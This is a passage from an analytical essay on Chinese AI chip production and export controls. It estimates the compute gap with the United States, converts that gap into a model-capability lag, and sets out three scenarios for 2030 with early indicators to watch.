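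Chinese companies are trying to train at this scale. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, those chips would need 83 days for 10^26 operations, so the claim is arithmetically possible. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). The report is thin, but if it is right, the order would take half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year and provide about as much computing power as Horinger.

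Export controls are therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded Chinese lab from training a model with 10^26 operations. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computing will also produce better models each year.

### Where scarcity hurts more

The final training run is only part of what a lab does with its chips. In the example, the 41-day run takes up 11% of the lab's yearly capacity. The rest has to cover failed runs, small experiments, practice problems for the model and serving customers. A lab with 3.5 times as many chips could finish the same run in 12 days, using 3% of its yearly capacity.

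Labs find better algorithms by running experiments. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. This is close to a square-root rule, where a lab needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

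Serving users takes chips roughly in proportion to use. A model does about two operations for each active parameter to process one token, so

tokens per second = chips × speed × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

If memory limits held the same 100,000 chips to 10% utilisation, they could process 80 million tokens a second, or about 7 trillion a day, with a model that has 50 billion active parameters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that a single American hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion a day. At the assumed rate, processing 40 trillion would take about 580,000 chips. Real services need fewer because they reuse earlier calculations and can process a user's input more efficiently than they write the reply.

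RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argued that, for the economy as a whole, America's lead in total computing power mattered more than how the best models compared, because a country needs chips to use AI widely. Parrack takes this further. If the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and both spend half a unit on research, the Americans have 8.5 left to run AI workers and the Chinese have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. A Chinese model could match the best American one on tests while far fewer people and companies could use it.

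### Turning a computing gap into months

Forecasters often express the gap between two countries' models as a lag. Suppose the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower, and effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows by a factor of g each year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R, so

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

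Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If labs also double the computing power they use for training each year, g is 12. For a ratio of 3.5, the lag is 1.25 ÷ 2.48 = 0.50 years, or six months. The table also shows the result if only the algorithms improve:

| Computing ratio | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 6 |
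|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (leading labs) | 6 months | 8 months |
| 9 (whole countries) | 11 months | 15 months |
| 25 (Nvidia's output against Huawei's) | 16 months | 22 months |

Wang estimates the actual American lead at six to nine months, which is much closer to what the ratio of computing power between leading labs implies than to what the ratio between countries implies. The lab ratio is also the better input, since no American lab has the whole country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to be only three to six months behind even if the United States has five times as much computing power, and notes that companies in both countries currently divide up the chips. A government that pooled them could shorten the lag. If five American labs split nine units of computing power equally and one Chinese lab had all of China's one unit, the ratio would be 1.8 and the lag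 under three months. But other Chinese labs and most users would then have almost no chips.

The formula's weakest assumption is that algorithms spread so quickly that both countries always have equally good ones. American labs now publish little about their algorithms, and McCandlish said Anthropic believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors. If a leading American lab's algorithms were three times as efficient as a Chinese lab's, the ratio of 3.5 would become 10.5, and the lag would almost double to 11 months.

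Some algorithms also work better at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and by a factor of four in a large one. A follower with less computing power would get less from the technique even if it knew every detail. But it can still close some of the gap by training its models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation) or by stealing the leader's work.

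The size of the current gap between Chinese and American models depends on what people measure. Cloutier and colleagues consider two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. They also warn that benchmarks become dated, so a Chinese model can match American ones on an old test but trail them on newer work. Comparisons of public models also leave out models that labs haven't released. OpenAI, for example, cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns.

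A lag can stay the same in months while the difference in capability grows. Suppose AI speeds up research and g, the annual growth factor for effective compute, rises from 12 to 50. A follower with one-ninth of the leader's effective compute would then be seven months behind instead of 11, because seven months of progress would be worth as much as 11 months was before.

### Three scenarios for 2030

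The histories of other Chinese industries suggest three paths for chip production. Each starts from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and multiplies it by growth in the number of chips and in their average speed:

| | As in vehicles | As in memory chips | As in aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, compared with 2026 | 9.4 times | 3 times | Unchanged |
| Average speed, compared with 2026 | 3.4 times | 3.4 times | 1.7 times |
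| Output in 2030 (H100-equivalents) | 35 million, or about 20 million with the memory limit | 11 million | 1.9 million |
| Share of an assumed Nvidia output of 200 million | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Lag with Chinese chips only, if g = 12 | 11 months | 14 months | 22 months |

In the vehicle scenario, chip production grows as fast as sales of new energy vehicles did from 2020 to 2024, when they rose from 1.37 million to 12.9 million. By 2030 the average chip is as fast as Huawei's planned Ascend 970. The result is implausible because there would be too little memory. Carmakers were able to grow ninefold in four years because battery makers could expand just as quickly. In an optimistic calculation, Epoch AI assumes that China makes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If it still had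 80% of Chinese output, the national total would be 15 to 22 million, so the table uses 20 million for the last two rows.

The second scenario is based on YMTC and CXMT, which have improved steadily but stayed some years behind the leaders. Chip production triples, in line with what analysts expect for CXMT's total memory capacity by 2030, and Huawei's designs improve as planned. The total computing power of the chips China produces grows tenfold, but its share hardly changes because Nvidia's output is also growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce almost 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and the 200 million in the table assumes this doubles by 2030.

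In the aircraft scenario, chip production stays flat, as deliveries of the C919 airliner did. Chinese memory only replaces the stockpile of foreign memory, and the average chip is no faster than the planned Ascend 960.

The lags in the last row assume the two countries divide their chips among labs in the same way. All three are longer than the current lag of six to nine months, because Chinese labs now also use Nvidia chips that they buy, rent or smuggle. For the next few years, access to those chips could affect Chinese models more than anything Huawei does.

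The follower scenario seems the most likely of the three. China can expand memory production without EUV machines, and Huawei has guaranteed customers and the first claim on SMIC's wafers. But SMIC would still lack the machines to make a chip that matches Nvidia's. Production growth may also come late. Epoch AI expects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei will make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, little more than its total this year. Production could therefore look stagnant for two years before memory supply catches up. Electric vehicle sales also stalled in 2019 and 2020, just before they took off.

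### When the clock started

Electric vehicles took about eleven years to go from the first subsidies for private buyers, in 2010, to the jump in sales in 2021. If chips take as long, the answer depends on which event counts as the start:

2014 (the first Big Fund) + 11 = 2025

2022 (broad export controls) + 11 = 2033

If 2014 is the right starting date, the take-off is already due. Huawei's output has nearly doubled this year, which looks a little like a take-off, but much of that output depends on foreign memory that is about to run out. The 2014 programme also had a different goal, since it mainly expanded foundries that used imported machines. China began seriously trying to replace the whole supply chain only after the American sanctions and controls. Because an AI chip needs every stage of that chain, the later date is the better guide to independent production.

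A take-off around 2033 would also fit the engineering plans. China's EUV project is unlikely to add much output before the early 2030s. Huawei's main alternative to EUV is to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, and it does not plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030. Still, the eleven-year figure comes from one industry, and Chinese petrol cars never took off.

Forecasts of Chinese AI capability depend on whether Chinese chipmaking takes off before or after the most important years of AI development. Someone who expects AI systems to take over most AI research by 2029 should give little weight to Chinese chip factories and a lot to the chips China already has, can import or can rent. Someone who expects slower progress into the late 2030s has much more reason to take the electric vehicle precedent seriously.

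### Published forecasts

Forecasters broadly agree that Huawei will stay well behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and its output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028 would raise that share only to about 11%. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects China's shortage to get worse, and says even making a hundred times as many chips by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's output in 2026.

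Forecasts of China's total computing power vary more, because they depend on American policy. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. If Washington approved exports of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's B300, the ratio would fall below four. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

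Anthropic describes two possible outcomes for 2028. In one, tighter controls and action against distillation give democracies a commanding lead, and in the other, China competes close to the frontier because controls stayed the same or loosened. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls as well as a security argument for them. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group considers whether the US will trade controls for Chinese concessions or enforce them strictly, and expects something in between.

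AI Futures Project expects Chinese models to lag American ones by three to six months. RAND's commentary predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. Wang's estimate of a six-to-nine-month gap in November 2026 suggests that they did not, or did so only briefly.

### Signs that would tell the scenarios apart

The three scenarios should start to diverge in 2027, when Huawei can no longer draw on its memory stockpile. The chip numbers below apply each scenario's growth to Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. The vehicle column uses the roughly 2.5-fold rise in sales from 2020 to 2021.

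| Sign | As in vehicles | As in memory chips | As in aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips made in 2027 | About 3.8 million | About 2 million | 1.5 million or fewer |
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month, end of 2027 | Far above 55,000 | About 55,000 | Far below 55,000 |
| Ascend 960 | On time, in large numbers | On time or slightly late | Very late or scarce |
| Wait for the latest Chinese chips | Weeks | Months | A year or more |
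| Training of leading Chinese models | Mostly on Chinese chips | On a mixture | Mostly on foreign chips |

The figure of 55,000 wafers is a SemiAnalysis forecast that Epoch AI uses in its model. A low number of Ascend chips in 2027 would not prove stagnation if CXMT were meeting that forecast, because the extra memory would reach finished chips months later. High sales would be much weaker evidence of what China can make if engineers took apart a new Ascend chip and found foreign memory.

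Market share is a poor indicator. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, but that share can rise in all three scenarios because Beijing and Washington both keep foreign chips out. New data centres are equally easy to misread, because China can build them much faster than it can fill them.

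The best early sign of Chinese AI capability after 2030 may come from Huawei's phones. Huawei's stacking method, LogicFolding, splits a processor over two layers and joins them with thousands of tiny copper connections. This packs more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. Huawei reports a 54% gain in density for its first phone chip made this way. A large AI chip is much harder to stack, because it runs hotter and both of its large layers have to work. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect rate where half of all two-layer phone chips work, only about 1% of two-layer stacks made from the largest AI dies would work.

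Huawei can buy most of the machines for joining two chip layers, since few are under export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. If Huawei starts selling large stacked AI chips in volume before 2030, forecasts that treat lithography as a fixed limit will need to change.
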